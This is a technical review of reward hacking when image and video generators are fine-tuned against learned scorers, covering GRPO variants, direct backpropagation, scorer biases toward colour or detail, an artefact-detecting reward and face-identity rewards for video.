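Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) was first developed for language models. It generates a group of outputs for the same prompt and uses their average as the typical score. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) and *DanceGRPO* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adapted it to image generators, and *DanceGRPO* also covers video.

Flow models posed an obstacle. Their steps are deterministic, so once the starting noise is fixed there is nothing to explore and no probability to raise. Liu and colleagues replaced the ordinary update with a random one:

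$$x_{t+\Delta t}=x_t+\Big[v_\theta+\frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\big(x_t+(1-t)v_\theta\big)\Big]\Delta t+\sigma_t\sqrt{|\Delta t|}\;\epsilon .$$

The expression $x_t+(1-t)v_\theta$ is the network's estimate of the noise in the image. Since $\Delta t$ is negative during generation, the step removes a little more of that noise than usual, and the last term replaces it with fresh noise. The two changes balance, so in theory the distribution of images at every noise level stays the same as in the original model. To save time, Liu and colleagues trained with 10 steps per image and kept 40 for normal use.

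For each prompt, the method then generates $G$ images, scores them and computes

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)} .$$

It applies $A_i$ to every denoising step of image $i$ through the clipped objective, then repeats the loop with the updated generator. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives essentially this loop as the generic form for flow models.

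Flow-GRPO also includes a KL penalty, which discourages departures from the original model. DanceGRPO leaves it out by default because Xue and colleagues saw little difference without it. They start all the images in a group from the same noise because they found that different starting noises led to reward hacking and unstable training on video. When they use several scorers, they compute an advantage for each and add them up, so that a scorer with a wide numerical range doesn't dominate the total.

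### When the scores in a group are almost equal

Dividing by the standard deviation puts the advantages for every prompt on the same scale, whether or not the images' scores differ much. If four images score 0.701, 0.702, 0.703 and 0.704, their mean is 0.7025 and their standard deviation is about 0.00112, so their advantages are about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34.

| Score | Score minus mean | Advantage |
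|---|---|---|
| 0.701 | −0.0015 | −1.34 |
| 0.702 | −0.0005 | −0.45 |
| 0.703 | +0.0005 | +0.45 |
| 0.704 | +0.0015 | +1.34 |

Scores of 0.55, 0.65, 0.75 and 0.85 would produce the same advantages, although the differences between them are 100 times larger. A prompt whose images get clearly different scores therefore has no more influence on training than one whose images score almost the same.

Tiny random differences in score slow training but tend to cancel over many groups, while a consistent bias does not. For example, if the scorer gives an extra 0.001 to whichever image is slightly more saturated, that bonus decides the order of otherwise equal images, and every such group pushes the generator towards saturation with a full-sized update.

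Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, call this an illusory advantage and consider it a root cause of hacking in these methods. When they fine-tuned the image generator FLUX.1-dev with Flow-GRPO, training on the scorer HPSv2 produced over-saturated images. Training on another scorer, UnifiedReward, produced unnaturally dark images while the score kept rising.

Their alternative, Pref-GRPO, replaces the scores with win rates. A vision-language model compares every pair of images in the group and picks the better one, and the reward of image $i$ is the share of its comparisons that it wins:

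$$w_i=\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\ne i}\mathbb 1(x_i\succ x_j).$$

The advantage is then the win rate minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation.

Win rates cannot shrink the updates either, because dividing by the standard deviation always gives advantages with an average square of 1. Wang and colleagues argue that win rates spread out between 0 and 1, so the division no longer inflates small gaps. But if the judge ranks the four images in the example above in the same order as the scorer did, their win rates are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. These have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.373, which give the same advantages as before: −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34.

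Win rates can still help by limiting the effect of outliers. If the best image scored 0.800 instead of 0.704, ordinary normalisation would give it an advantage of 1.73 and the other three about −0.6 each, but the win rates would not change. More importantly, the ranking now comes from a judge that compares two images directly, which Wang and colleagues expect to be more reliable for close calls than scoring each image separately. However, Pref-GRPO will still amplify any consistent bias in the judge.

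The Pref-GRPO version scored highest, at 69.5, on a benchmark of detailed prompts that Wang and colleagues built themselves. The original FLUX scored 61.3, the version trained on HPSv2 58.8 and the version trained on UnifiedReward 63.6. In their sample images, the Pref-GRPO version also avoided the garish and dark styles. But the pairwise judge, UnifiedReward-Think, is a different model from the scorers in the other runs, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the win rates and how much from a better judge. The method also takes more computation, since a group of eight images needs 28 comparisons instead of eight scores.

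### Is direct backpropagation easier to hack?

Zhang and colleagues hypothesized in 2024 that methods with access to the scorer's gradient are more prone to reward hacking than reinforcement learning. For evidence, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2 on ImageReward with five methods, running each until its score levelled off, except for one that diverged. Human raters then compared the images. The table shows the scores on prompts from real users.

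| Method | ImageReward (the training score) | LAION aesthetic score | Rank among the five by human preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.170 | 5.783 | not ranked |
| Policy gradient | 0.845 | 5.918 | 1 |
| Reward-weighted training | 0.438 | 5.821 | 2 |
| DRaFT | 0.818 | 5.645 | 3 |
| ReFL | 1.290 | 5.845 | 4 |

Reward-weighted training uses images from the original model and gives the higher-scoring ones more weight. RAFT, the method in fifth place, was the one that diverged. Zhang and colleagues also show over-detailed images with high-frequency noise from DRaFT and ReFL, and cite the collapse reported by Clark and colleagues.

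ReFL's low rank is weak evidence for the hypothesis because ReFL reached a much higher training score. Its images may look worse because training went further. Reward-weighted training also fits that explanation, since it had the lowest training score of the four methods and ranked second.

The comparison between DRaFT and the policy gradient is more informative. Their scores were close, at 0.818 for DRaFT and 0.845 for the policy gradient, and people preferred the policy-gradient images. On a second set of prompts the gap was wider, at 0.632 and 0.731. As a safeguard, the policy-gradient run also kept training on the original denoising task, using 12 million images that an aesthetic predictor had rated 6 or higher. DRaFT, as Clark and colleagues describe it, does not include this training. That difference could explain the better-looking images, and the higher aesthetic score in particular,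 even if the two families of methods perform equally well.

Later work found many cases of reward hacking in training that doesn't use the scorer's gradient. Wang and colleagues' garish and dark images came from policy-gradient training, as did the over-saturated Janus-Pro images that Hong and colleagues reported. Xue and colleagues found that training on HPS alone tended to make images look unnaturally "oily". On FLUX, it raised the HPS score from 0.304 to 0.372, but the CLIP score, which measures agreement with the prompt, fell from 0.405 to 0.376. The score on GenEval, a test of object counts, colours and positions, fell from 0.659 to 0.561. The same training raised all three scores on the much older Stable Diffusion 1.4, so training on a scorer that improves a weak generator may still harm a strong one.

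Liu and colleagues report very little hacking with Flow-GRPO. Two of their three rewards were programs that checked objects or lettering, which depend less on learned preferences. The third was PickScore, and when they trained on it without the KL penalty, the images lost diversity. They also judged image quality with other learned scorers, which may not detect hacking. For example, in *Pref-GRPO*, the version of FLUX trained on HPSv2 beat the original on three scorers not used in its training, even though its images tended to be over-saturated.

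None of these studies compares hacking in the two families at equal reward. Xue and colleagues came close when they trained Stable Diffusion with both ReFL and DanceGRPO and reached HPS scores of 0.357 and 0.365, but that comparison covers only the scores, not how the images looked. A proper test would train the same original model with a method from each family and the same safeguards, save versions whose scores on new prompts match at several levels, and have people compare the images at each level.

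The claim that direct backpropagation is easier to hack than policy-gradient training remains untested, but it is plausible for one kind of weakness. Policy-gradient training averages the score over random noise, so it should have trouble finding a fine pattern that raises the score only when hundreds of thousands of values line up. Direct backpropagation follows the scorer's gradient, which leads straight to such patterns. Policy-gradient training can more easily find extra saturation, because some random samples will be slightly more saturated than others. It can also find copied faces if the original model already produces a few. Against these hacks it offers little protection and may only delay them.

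### One score for every denoising step

When an image scores well, all the policy-gradient methods above give each of its denoising steps the same advantage, as *Principled RL for Flow Matching Emerges from the Chunk-level Policy Optimization* (2025) points out. The first step, which dealt with almost pure noise, gets as much credit as the step that shaped a face. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) describes this as a severe credit assignment problem, meaning that the training signal doesn't show which steps made the image good.

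In several 2026 papers, one group of researchers argues that using the final score as the reward for every denoising step encourages reward hacking. In *Explore or Converge?*, Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026) divide denoising into three stages. Early on, the image is mostly noise, so its state is a poor predictor of the final score. In the middle, the structure forms, and decisions affect the score consistently. By the end, the structure is fixed, so the only way left to raise the score is to exaggerate local detail. They argue that repeating the final score at every step rewards such shortcuts and leads to repetitive structures and over-amplified patterns.

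The mathematics supports only part of this argument. In the policy-gradient formula, every step receives the final score, and the sum over steps is exactly the gradient of the average final score. Repeating the score therefore doesn't change the method's objective, apart from small effects of clipping, but it makes the gradient estimate noisier because early decisions get credit for later luck. A method that assigned credit perfectly would still exploit a flawed scorer, perhaps more efficiently. The argument is stronger for the late steps, where most of the remaining ways to raise the score may be bad.

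Yan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested the idea fairly directly in *Do Less, Achieve More*. Their method, AdaScope, does not change the reward and trains only on the middle steps. It starts when the image's agreement with the prompt changes at a steady rate and stops when the gain in reward per step levels off. On average, this range ran from about step 5 to step 32. They added AdaScope to four existing methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and trained each until the aesthetic score reached 7, so the methods are compared at equal reward. They measured diversity as the average LPIPS distance between images.

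| Method | Diversity, all steps | Diversity, middle steps | ImageReward, all steps | ImageReward, middle steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPO | 0.581 | 0.672 | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| DPOK | 0.623 | 0.674 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| D3PO | 0.620 | 0.665 | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| TDPO | 0.412 | 0.604 | −0.47 | 0.07 |

Diversity rose in all four cases, and training took 31% to 58% less time. Scores on ImageReward, which was not used in training, rose for three methods and fell for D3PO. This is decent evidence that leaving out the first and last steps reduces the loss of diversity at a given score. Because both ends were left out together, the results cannot show that the late steps caused the loss.

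*Explore or Converge?* describes SGPO, a more elaborate method that gives each stage its own reward. It rewards early steps for moving away from the starting noise and late steps for staying close to what the original model would have produced. In the middle steps, the reward is the score plus a bonus for exploration. With the aesthetic score held near 6, SGPO reached an FID of 49, compared with 95 for DDPO. FID measures the distance between two collections of images, and lower is better. SGPO's diversity was 0.653, compared with 0.601 for DDPO and 0.646 for the original model.

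These gains may not come from better credit assignment. The late-stage reward restrains drift, much as a KL penalty is meant to, and such restraints can reduce hacking however a method divides up the score. Yan and colleagues also tried a simpler variant, this time trained on PickScore, with a fixed exploration bonus at every step and no stages. Ordinary training gave an aesthetic score of 5.310, the simpler variant 5.674 and the full method 5.808. The simpler variant therefore achieved almost three-quarters of the full method's improvement in aesthetic score, but only about a third of its improvement on a measure of diversity.

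*PAST* (Yan, Peng and colleagues, 2026) combines a similar reward for moving away from the noise with a rule that, during training, stops denoising early once the image is clean and matches the prompt. It also strengthens the KL penalty as denoising proceeds, so it is again hard to separate the effect of how credit is assigned from the effect of the penalty.

In the 2024 comparison, Zhang and colleagues used DRaFT-LV, a version of DRaFT whose gradient passes through only the last step. If generators do learn to exaggerate detail in late steps, the high-frequency noise in DRaFT-LV's images could come from the choice of step and have little to do with the scorer's gradient.

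## What goes wrong with quality and aesthetic scores

Different scorers tend to spoil images in different ways. In 2023, Clark and colleagues ran DRaFT on the same animal prompts with the LAION aesthetic predictor, PickScore and HPSv2 in turn. The three sets of images looked quite different, and HPSv2 generally made them more colourful and less photorealistic. Later studies found similar failures with newer generators, though they don't always agree about which scorer causes which failure.

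### Early observations with DRaFT

Clark and colleagues tried two ways to stop the collapse into near-identical pictures that they saw with the aesthetic predictor. They added dropout to the predictor, which switches off a random share of its internal values, but the images still collapsed when the share was 95%. Dropout probably failed because it makes the score noisier without changing which kind of picture scores highest on average. They also rewarded differences between images in the same batch, measured with LPIPS. This increased variety but lowered the aesthetic score, and the images could look overly stylised.

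After a longer training run on a weighted sum of all three scorers, the generator almost always followed the prompt "a raccoon washing dishes", which the original model followed less than half the time. But it also added elaborate detail when the prompt asked for a simple drawing.

Simpler rewards made it easier to see what had gone wrong. Clark and colleagues rewarded an object detector's score for strawberries on the prompt "a bowl of fruit", and the bowls filled with more and more strawberries. Another reward favoured images that are hard to compress as JPEG files. Too much training on it covered the pictures in fine, high-contrast texture and gave an octopus more than eight arms. When they trained on the CLIP similarity between image and prompt, the similarity rose, but image quality got worse after many steps.

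### Colour, light and detail

Shen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference*, link HPSv2 to reddish tones, PickScore to purple images and ImageReward to overexposure. They also fine-tuned FLUX.1-dev on HPS with three existing methods and had people rate the results on 500 prompts. The last two columns give the share of ratings in the top category, "excellent".

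| Version of FLUX | HPS (the training score) | GenEval (objects and positions) | Excellent for realism | Excellent overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.289 | 0.678 | 8.2% | 5.3% |
| ReFL | 0.298 | 0.656 | 5.5% | 3.1% |
| DRaFT-LV | 0.296 | 0.636 | 8.3% | 4.7% |
| DanceGRPO | 0.297 | 0.585 | 5.3% | 3.7% |

All three methods raised HPS, but the overall share of excellent ratings fell for each, although the drop for DRaFT-LV is small enough to be due to chance. These shares don't reflect changes among the lower categories. Even so, the human ratings are evidence of reward hacking in the stricter sense, where the fine-tuned model's results are worse than the original model's.

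The three trained versions in the table have nearly equal HPS scores, so their overall ratings can help show whether direct backpropagation is more prone to reward hacking than policy-gradient training. DanceGRPO, the only policy-gradient method of the three, is rated between the other two. This is a single comparison at one level of reward, but it does not support the idea that access to the scorer's gradient makes hacking worse.

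The same bias in a scorer can help one generator and do little for another. Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Follow-Your-Preference*, studied inpainting, where a generator fills in a missing part of an image. For each prompt, they generated 16 candidates, used a scorer to pick the best and worst, and trained the generator to favour the best over the worst. HPSv2 gave higher scores to images with bright light, rich detail and vivid colour, while PickScore tended to do the opposite.

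GPT-4 scored the results. BrushNet, an inpainting model whose images are already vibrant, scored 79.4 before training, 82.7 after training on PickScore's choices and 79.9 after training on HPSv2's. FLUX.1 Fill, whose images are plainer, rose from 83.9 to 84.2 with PickScore and 84.7 with HPSv2. The 0.5-point gap between the two FLUX.1 Fill results is weak evidence, since training on randomly chosen pairs moved the model's score by 0.4.

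The generator's starting point may also explain some conflicting reports about detail. Zhang and colleagues saw over-detailed, noisy images after training against ImageReward, but Shen, Li and colleagues cite work in which popular scorers gave higher scores to smooth images with little detail. Predicting a failure from the choice of scorer alone is therefore risky.

### Repeated styles and ignored prompts

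*Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* (2024) compares generators trained to similar aesthetic scores, close to 7. Two existing methods, DDPO, which uses reinforcement learning, and AlignProp, which uses direct backpropagation, both produced images with much the same style, background and sunlight. On new prompts such as "a green colored rabbit" and "four wolves in the park", they followed the requested colours and counts less well than the paper's own method did.

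Fine-tuning can also reduce variety in ways that are hard to see in any single image. Zhang and colleagues sorted generated people into four skin-tone classes and measured how far the shares were from 25% each, on a scale from 0 (equal shares) to about 0.87 (everyone in one class). Training Stable Diffusion 2 on ImageReward narrowed the range of skin tones, raising this figure from 0.567 to 0.659. Training on skin-tone diversity instead lowered it to 0.479, but the ImageReward score dropped from 0.273 to 0.093.

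Newer scorers have not stopped generators from ignoring prompts. Ma and colleagues report less reward hacking with HPSv3 than with three older scorers in their own comparison on Stable Diffusion 1.4, which ran for 300 training iterations. Kao and colleagues trained a generator on HPSv3 for 500 steps and then asked for a conical chef's hat hidden behind a spherical snowball. The generator added a person who was not in the prompt, and the image still received a high score. Kao and colleagues report that standard scorers often give too much weight to bright light, high contrast, sharp detail and compositions built around people.

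*Learning Sampling Parameters for Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a similar case in which HPSv3 scored a colour picture above a black-and-white one, although the prompt asked for black and white. The researchers tuned sampling settings instead of the generator's weights. For most settings, tuning raised the images' win rate under HPSv3 but lowered it under Gemini, the second judge. Gemini has biases too, but anyone can check the black-and-white error against the prompt.

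Training a generator on a better scorer can clearly improve its images. *HPSv3++* (2026) compares two versions of the generator Qwen-Image whose Flow-GRPO training differed only in the scorer. Twelve annotators compared their images on 100 prompts and preferred the version trained on HPSv3++ to the one trained on HPSv3 in 77.5% of comparisons. The test didn't include the original model, so it doesn't show that training on HPSv3 had made the generator worse.

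### Four rewards and eight metrics on Janus-Pro

The studies above each report one or two failures, usually while presenting a new method. Hong and colleagues set out to compare failures, so they trained the same generator on four different rewards and tracked eight metrics throughout. They used the 1-billion-parameter version of Janus-Pro, which generates an image as a series of discrete tokens, much as a language model generates text, rather than by diffusion.

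The first reward was HPS. The second came from Grounding DINO, which detects objects named in the prompt and is unrelated to the DINO embeddings described earlier. The third, called ORM, is a multimodal language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt. The fourth combined HPS with Grounding DINO. Each run was planned for about 3,000 steps.

The eight metrics included the three scorers used as rewards. The LAION aesthetic predictor, PickScore and an image-quality predictor called DeQA measured the look of the image. VQAScore measured agreement with the text. It is the probability that a vision-language model answers "yes" when asked whether the image shows what the prompt describes. UnifiedReward measured both look and agreement with the text.

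Training on HPS raised HPS and the aesthetic score but clearly lowered the Grounding DINO and ORM scores. The metrics for this run began to collapse shortly after 1,200 steps, so Hong and colleagues plotted only the steps before the collapse. Training on Grounding DINO or ORM steadily raised the score being trained on but lowered HPS, the aesthetic score and DeQA. The combined reward gave steadier, more moderate gains. PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward did not rise consistently under any reward.

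The images matched these trends. HPS produced vivid backgrounds and striking colours but less accurate objects and positions. Grounding DINO and ORM produced simpler scenes centred on the requested objects, losing much of the setting and some variety and realism. Adding Grounding DINO to HPS did not remove the over-saturation.

Structural defects appeared under all four rewards. Hong and colleagues show duplicated limbs, a human body merged with a bear's head and tennis rackets with impossible shapes. These examples come from a generator without denoising steps, so structural defects can't all be a side effect of how diffusion training assigns credit to those steps.

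To find out why no reward prevented such defects, Hong and colleagues tested scorers on 202 pairs of images, each with a clean and a defective image for the same prompt. A scorer gets 1 point for rating the clean image higher and half a point for a tie, and its accuracy is its average points per pair.

| Scorer | Clean image higher | Tie | Defective image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
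| MANIQA (image quality) | 80 | 0 | 122 | 0.39 |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 0.51 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 |

Random guessing would pick the clean image about 87 to 115 times in 95% of such tests. HPS and DeQA fall inside that range. MANIQA and the aesthetic predictor fall below it, so they tended to score the defective image higher on these pairs.

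Grounding DINO and ORM have accuracies similar to that of HPS, but for different reasons. Grounding DINO gave both images the same score in 143 pairs, so in most pairs the defect didn't affect its score. In the other 59, it chose the clean image 46 times and the defective one only 13 times. If all the images in a GRPO group tie, every advantage is zero, and training does nothing to discourage a defect such as a third arm.

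One pair of images, generated from a prompt for rubber-soled shoes and a wooden chair, illustrates both problems. HPS scored the defective image slightly higher than the other (0.336 against 0.329), while Grounding DINO scored both images 0.4 and ORM scored both 1.0.

### Building ArtifactReward from about 200 images

ArtifactReward, the last row of the table, is Hong and colleagues' attempt to fill this gap. It needs no training of network weights. It puts a question about defects to an existing vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, and reads off the probabilities that the model assigns to the answers "yes" and "no":

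$$R=\frac{1}{1+e^{\log p_{\text{yes}}-\log p_{\text{no}}}}=\frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{yes}}+p_{\text{no}}}.$$

If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.2 and "no" a probability of 0.6, the reward is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75.

The result depends heavily on how one words the question, so Hong and colleagues optimised the wording automatically, using about 200 generated images with labels for "defective" and "clean". They started from a short question about whether the image contains unrealistic artefacts. In each round, the procedure finds the images that the current question gets wrong and draws several small samples from them. For each sample, a language model works out what the question failed to cover and writes a revised version. The procedure then scores every version by

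$$y\log p_{\text{yes}}+(1-y)\log(1-p_{\text{yes}}),$$

summed over the images, where $y$ is 1 for a defective image and 0 for a clean one, and $p_{\text{yes}}$ has been rescaled so that the two probabilities add up to 1. The best few versions go into the next round. One of the resulting questions names irregular lighting, misplaced objects and blending errors, and tells the model to disregard deliberate artistic styles and surreal elements.

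The accuracy of 0.80 is probably somewhat inflated, because Hong and colleagues tuned the question on the same kind of images as those in the test. The other eight scorers did not have this advantage, and it is larger if any of the tuning images also appear in the test.

They then added ArtifactReward to each of the earlier rewards and trained Janus-Pro again. Their main evaluation used WISE, a benchmark on which GPT-4o rates each image for consistency with the prompt (weighted 0.7 in the total), realism (0.2) and aesthetic quality (0.1).

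| Janus-Pro version | Consistency | Realism | Aesthetic quality | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, original | 0.2420 | 0.3550 | 0.3790 | 0.2783 |
| 1B, HPS | 0.2960 | 0.4515 | 0.6115 | 0.3587 |
| 1B, HPS + ArtifactReward | 0.3000 | 0.5760 | 0.5470 | 0.3799 |
| 7B, original | 0.4340 | 0.5470 | 0.5528 | 0.4685 |
| 7B, HPS | 0.4160 | 0.4745 | 0.6530 | 0.4514 |
| 7B, HPS + ArtifactReward | 0.4255 | 0.6605 | 0.5815 | 0.4881 |

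On the smaller model, adding ArtifactReward to HPS raised realism from 0.4515 to 0.5760 and lowered aesthetic quality from 0.6115 to 0.5470. Consistency barely changed, so the better total comes almost entirely from realism. Hong and colleagues attribute the aesthetic loss to less exaggerated colour. If they are right, GPT-4o also rates over-saturated images somewhat too highly on aesthetics, and part of the drop reflects an improvement in the images.

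Adding ArtifactReward also raised realism with the other rewards, from 0.4100 to 0.5550 with Grounding DINO, from 0.4750 to 0.5600 with ORM, and from 0.4805 to 0.5765 with HPS and Grounding DINO together. When Hong and colleagues added it to a mix of four scorers, realism still rose from 0.4945 to 0.5580. Combining several of the usual scorers had evidently not covered these defects.

On WISE, the smaller generator trained on HPS alone scores higher than the original on all three measures, including realism. On the 7B model, however, HPS lowered both consistency and realism below the original. Xue and colleagues saw the same contrast between Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the stronger FLUX. A weak generator has more to gain from a rough guide to quality, so the harm may appear only after the generator has improved as much as the score allows.

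All the benchmarks in the study use models as judges, and their results don't fully agree. Training with HPS slightly lowered the smaller generator's score on EvalAlign, which rates how faithful an image is to reality and to the prompt, from 0.7642 to 0.7569, even though WISE showed a large gain in realism. Adding ArtifactReward raised the EvalAlign score to 0.9302. The effect of ArtifactReward is in the same direction across these benchmarks, but human ratings would make its size easier to trust. Vision-language models may judge what looks artificial in similar ways, so a generator trained to score well with one could also score well with another without its images looking better to people.

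Janus-Pro is also a small model by current standards, and its defects are often crude. A hand-built set of 202 pairs may contain few of the subtler mistakes a stronger generator makes.

### Which failures are scorer errors?

The same flaw in an image can come from an incomplete target or from an error in the scorer. When Clark and colleagues fine-tuned a generator with a reward for large JPEG files, it filled images with fine texture. The scores were correct, because such images are hard to compress, but the target was incomplete, since nobody wants an image only for its file size. If a preference model gives a high score to similar texture that people dislike, the scorer is wrong.

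The reddish, purple and overexposed images are scorer errors, like the over-saturation under HPS. HPSv3's choice of a colour picture for a black-and-white prompt is also an error, because it receives the prompt and is meant to predict which image people would choose. The LAION aesthetic predictor does not receive the prompt, so when it gives a high score to a beautiful rabbit of the wrong colour, the problem is an incomplete target. The target is similarly incomplete in the case of the extra strawberries and in rewards for legible lettering, which can ruin the rest of the image.

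Structural defects belong in both groups. Grounding DINO doesn't measure defects such as a duplicated limb, which explains its many ties. HPS and the aesthetic predictor are supposed to reflect what people like, and most people would mark down a portrait of someone with three arms, so their failures on the 202 pairs are errors. Combining HPS with Grounding DINO helped only partly because, although each supplied something the other lacked, Grounding DINO doesn't measure colour and neither reliably detects defects.

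Diversity falls because the target is incomplete. All the preference and aesthetic scorers discussed here rate one image at a time, so they can't measure variety across a set. Even a perfect judge of single images would give a hundred copies of one excellent picture the same average score as a hundred different pictures of equal quality. Better preference data may well reduce the garish colour, but it can't fix the loss of diversity.

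ArtifactReward adds a missing part of the target, but it is also a learned scorer and makes errors. It rated the defective image higher in 39 of the 202 pairs, and a generator trained on it for long enough may learn to produce more images like the defective ones in those 39 pairs.

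## What goes wrong with face and voice identity scores

Face recognisers usually measure identity more reliably than aesthetic predictors measure aesthetic quality, so the main problem with using them as rewards is that identity is only part of what the generator should get right. The same is true of the encoders that compare voices.

### Why a copy scores highest

The surest way to reach a cosine similarity of 1 is to reproduce the reference image. The more strongly pose, expression and lighting affect the embedding, the more a generator's score drops when it changes them.

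Suppose that every embedding has length 1, and that photos of one person lie at an angle $\alpha$ from a direction $u$ that is typical of that person. The embeddings of the reference image and of a generated image of the same person are then

$$r=\cos\alpha\,u+\sin\alpha\,n,\qquad g=\cos\alpha\,u+\sin\alpha\,m,$$

where $n$ and $m$ are unit vectors at right angles to $u$ that carry the traces of pose, expression and lighting. Their similarity is

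$$g\cdot r=\cos^2\alpha+\sin^2\alpha\,(m\cdot n).$$

The first term is the same for all such photos of the person, and the second is largest when $m=n$. If the angle were 30°, for example, a copy would score 1, a face lying exactly on $u$, with no such traces, would score 0.87, and a picture with an unrelated pose and expression would score 0.75. Training on this score therefore favours the expression in the reference image over any other, including the one described in the prompt.

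Video generators that animate a photo can easily copy the face from it, because the photo is the first frame and the generator only has to keep the face as it is. In an example from Shen and colleagues, their final method shows the person opening their eyes as the prompt requires, while two versions with weaker safeguards produce a rigid face that stays close to the photo.

### An early identity reward for still images

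Chen and colleagues described ID-Aligner in 2024 as the first method they knew of that used feedback learning to generate images of a given person. They started from IP-Adapter, an add-on that feeds a face embedding into an image generator, and trained it with a method much like ReFL. The loss was 1 minus the similarity between the generated face and a single reference face. A second reward covered visual appeal and body structure.

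| Generator | Face similarity | CLIP similarity to the reference image | CLIP similarity to the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, before | 0.739 | 0.684 | 22.0 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, after | 0.800 | 0.727 | 20.6 |
| SDXL, before | 0.512 | 0.541 | 24.5 |
| SDXL, after | 0.619 | 0.602 | 23.7 |

Outputs from both generators matched the prompt less closely. Chen and colleagues concede that making a model focus on identity inevitably weakens its adherence to the prompt somewhat, and note that other identity methods have the same problem.

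The ID-Aligner paper counts higher CLIP similarity to the reference image as a gain in consistency. But CLIP compares whole images, so the higher score could equally mean that the generator copied more of the photo than just the face. The paper doesn't measure expression or pose, so its figures can't distinguish between these explanations. In a small study with 10 users and four systems, ID-Aligner came first for visual appeal and second for both likeness and agreement with the prompt. These results are decent overall, so this looks more like an early sign of reward hacking than a full case of it.

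### How IPRO trains a video generator on faces

Shen and colleagues' identity-preserving reward-guided optimization (IPRO) addresses a common failure in animated photos. When the face is small and the person jumps or turns, small errors build up from frame to frame until the person looks like someone else. For training, they collected videos in which no face was larger than 100 by 100 pixels. They dropped clips that had a detectable face in fewer than 40% of the frames or in which phones or masks covered the face.

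Shen and colleagues train the generator against ArcFace's score using direct reward backpropagation, truncated as in DRaFT-K. The generator makes a video from pure noise in 8 steps, and ArcFace's gradient passes back through the last 4. They chose 4 because more steps brought little further gain. Face similarity was 0.6593 with one step, 0.6942 with four and 0.6966 with five. The larger Wan 2.2 model has separate networks for the noisier and cleaner steps, and they trained only the one for the cleaner steps. On a face this small, even the expression is fine detail, so late steps can probably freeze it.

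Earlier methods compared each generated frame either with one reference image or with the frame at the same moment in the real video. Shen and colleagues instead collect the faces from all $F$ frames of the real video into a pool. With $\phi$ for ArcFace's embedding, $\hat x_i$ for the generated frames and $x_j$ for the real ones, the score of one generated frame is its average similarity to the pool, and the reward is the average over the $F'$ generated frames:

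$$s_i=\frac1F\sum_{j=1}^{F}\cos\big(\phi(\hat x_i),\phi(x_j)\big),\qquad R_{\text{face}}=\frac1{F'}\sum_{i=1}^{F'}s_i .$$

To see what the pool changes in the example with the 30° angle, suppose it holds ten frames of the same person, including the reference image, with poses and expressions that are unrelated to one another.

| Generated face | Similarity to the reference image | Average similarity to the pool |
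|---|---|---|
| Copy of the reference image | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Face exactly on the typical direction $u$ | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| New, unrelated pose and expression | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The advantage of a copy over a new expression shrinks from 0.25 to about 0.03, which removes most of the reason to copy. The pool would help less in practice because neighbouring video frames look alike. If the person barely moves, the pool would hardly differ from a single photo.

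Shen and colleagues say that the pool allows natural variation across frames. The formula allows this variation but doesn't reward it, because it scores every generated frame separately against the same pool, so the highest-scoring face is the same in every frame. In the example, the real video would average about 0.78 against its own pool, which is lower than the score of a motionless typical face.

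The other safeguard is a KL penalty. At each of the last $K$ steps it compares the velocity $v_\theta$ that the fine-tuned network predicts with the velocity $v_{\theta_0}$ that the original model would predict for the same noisy video:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{KL}}=\sum_{t=1}^{K}\omega'_t\,\big\|v_\theta(x_t,t)-v_{\theta_0}(x_t,t)\big\|^2,\qquad \mathcal L=\lambda_1\mathcal L_{\text{reward}}+\lambda_2\mathcal L_{\text{KL}} .$$

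Here $\omega'_t$ sets the weight of each step. The main setting uses $\lambda_1=0.1$ and $\lambda_2=1$, and training lasts only 100 updates of 64 videos each.

### The highest scores came with the stiffest faces

To measure hacking, Shen and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, a vision-language model, whether each generated video was over-optimised. The instructions described the signs as an unnaturally rigid face, missing changes of expression, motion that does not suit the content, and blending or warping artefacts. Gemini could answer only yes or no. Face similarity in the table is measured between the generated frames and the input photo.

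| Version of Wan 2.2 | Penalty weight divided by reward weight | Face similarity | Judged as hacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | no training | 0.5780 | 7% |
| Face pool, strong KL penalty | 100 | 0.6371 | 9% |
| Face pool, standard KL penalty (final method) | 10 | 0.6942 | 10% |
| Face pool, weak KL penalty | 1 | 0.7215 | 52% |
| KL penalty, no face pool | standard | 0.7388 | 52% |
| Face pool, no KL penalty | 0 | 0.7544 | 58% |

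The rows are in order of increasing face similarity, and the hacking rate never falls from one row to the next. A developer who picked the version with the highest similarity would have picked the one that produced stiff faces most often. The training curve wouldn't have revealed the problem either, since the face score rose steadily throughout.

Neither safeguard was enough by itself. The pool alone left 58% of videos stiff and the penalty alone 52%, while the two together brought the rate down to 10%. A likely explanation is that the pool reduces the gain from copying but doesn't eliminate it, and the penalty is only large enough to outweigh the reduced gain.

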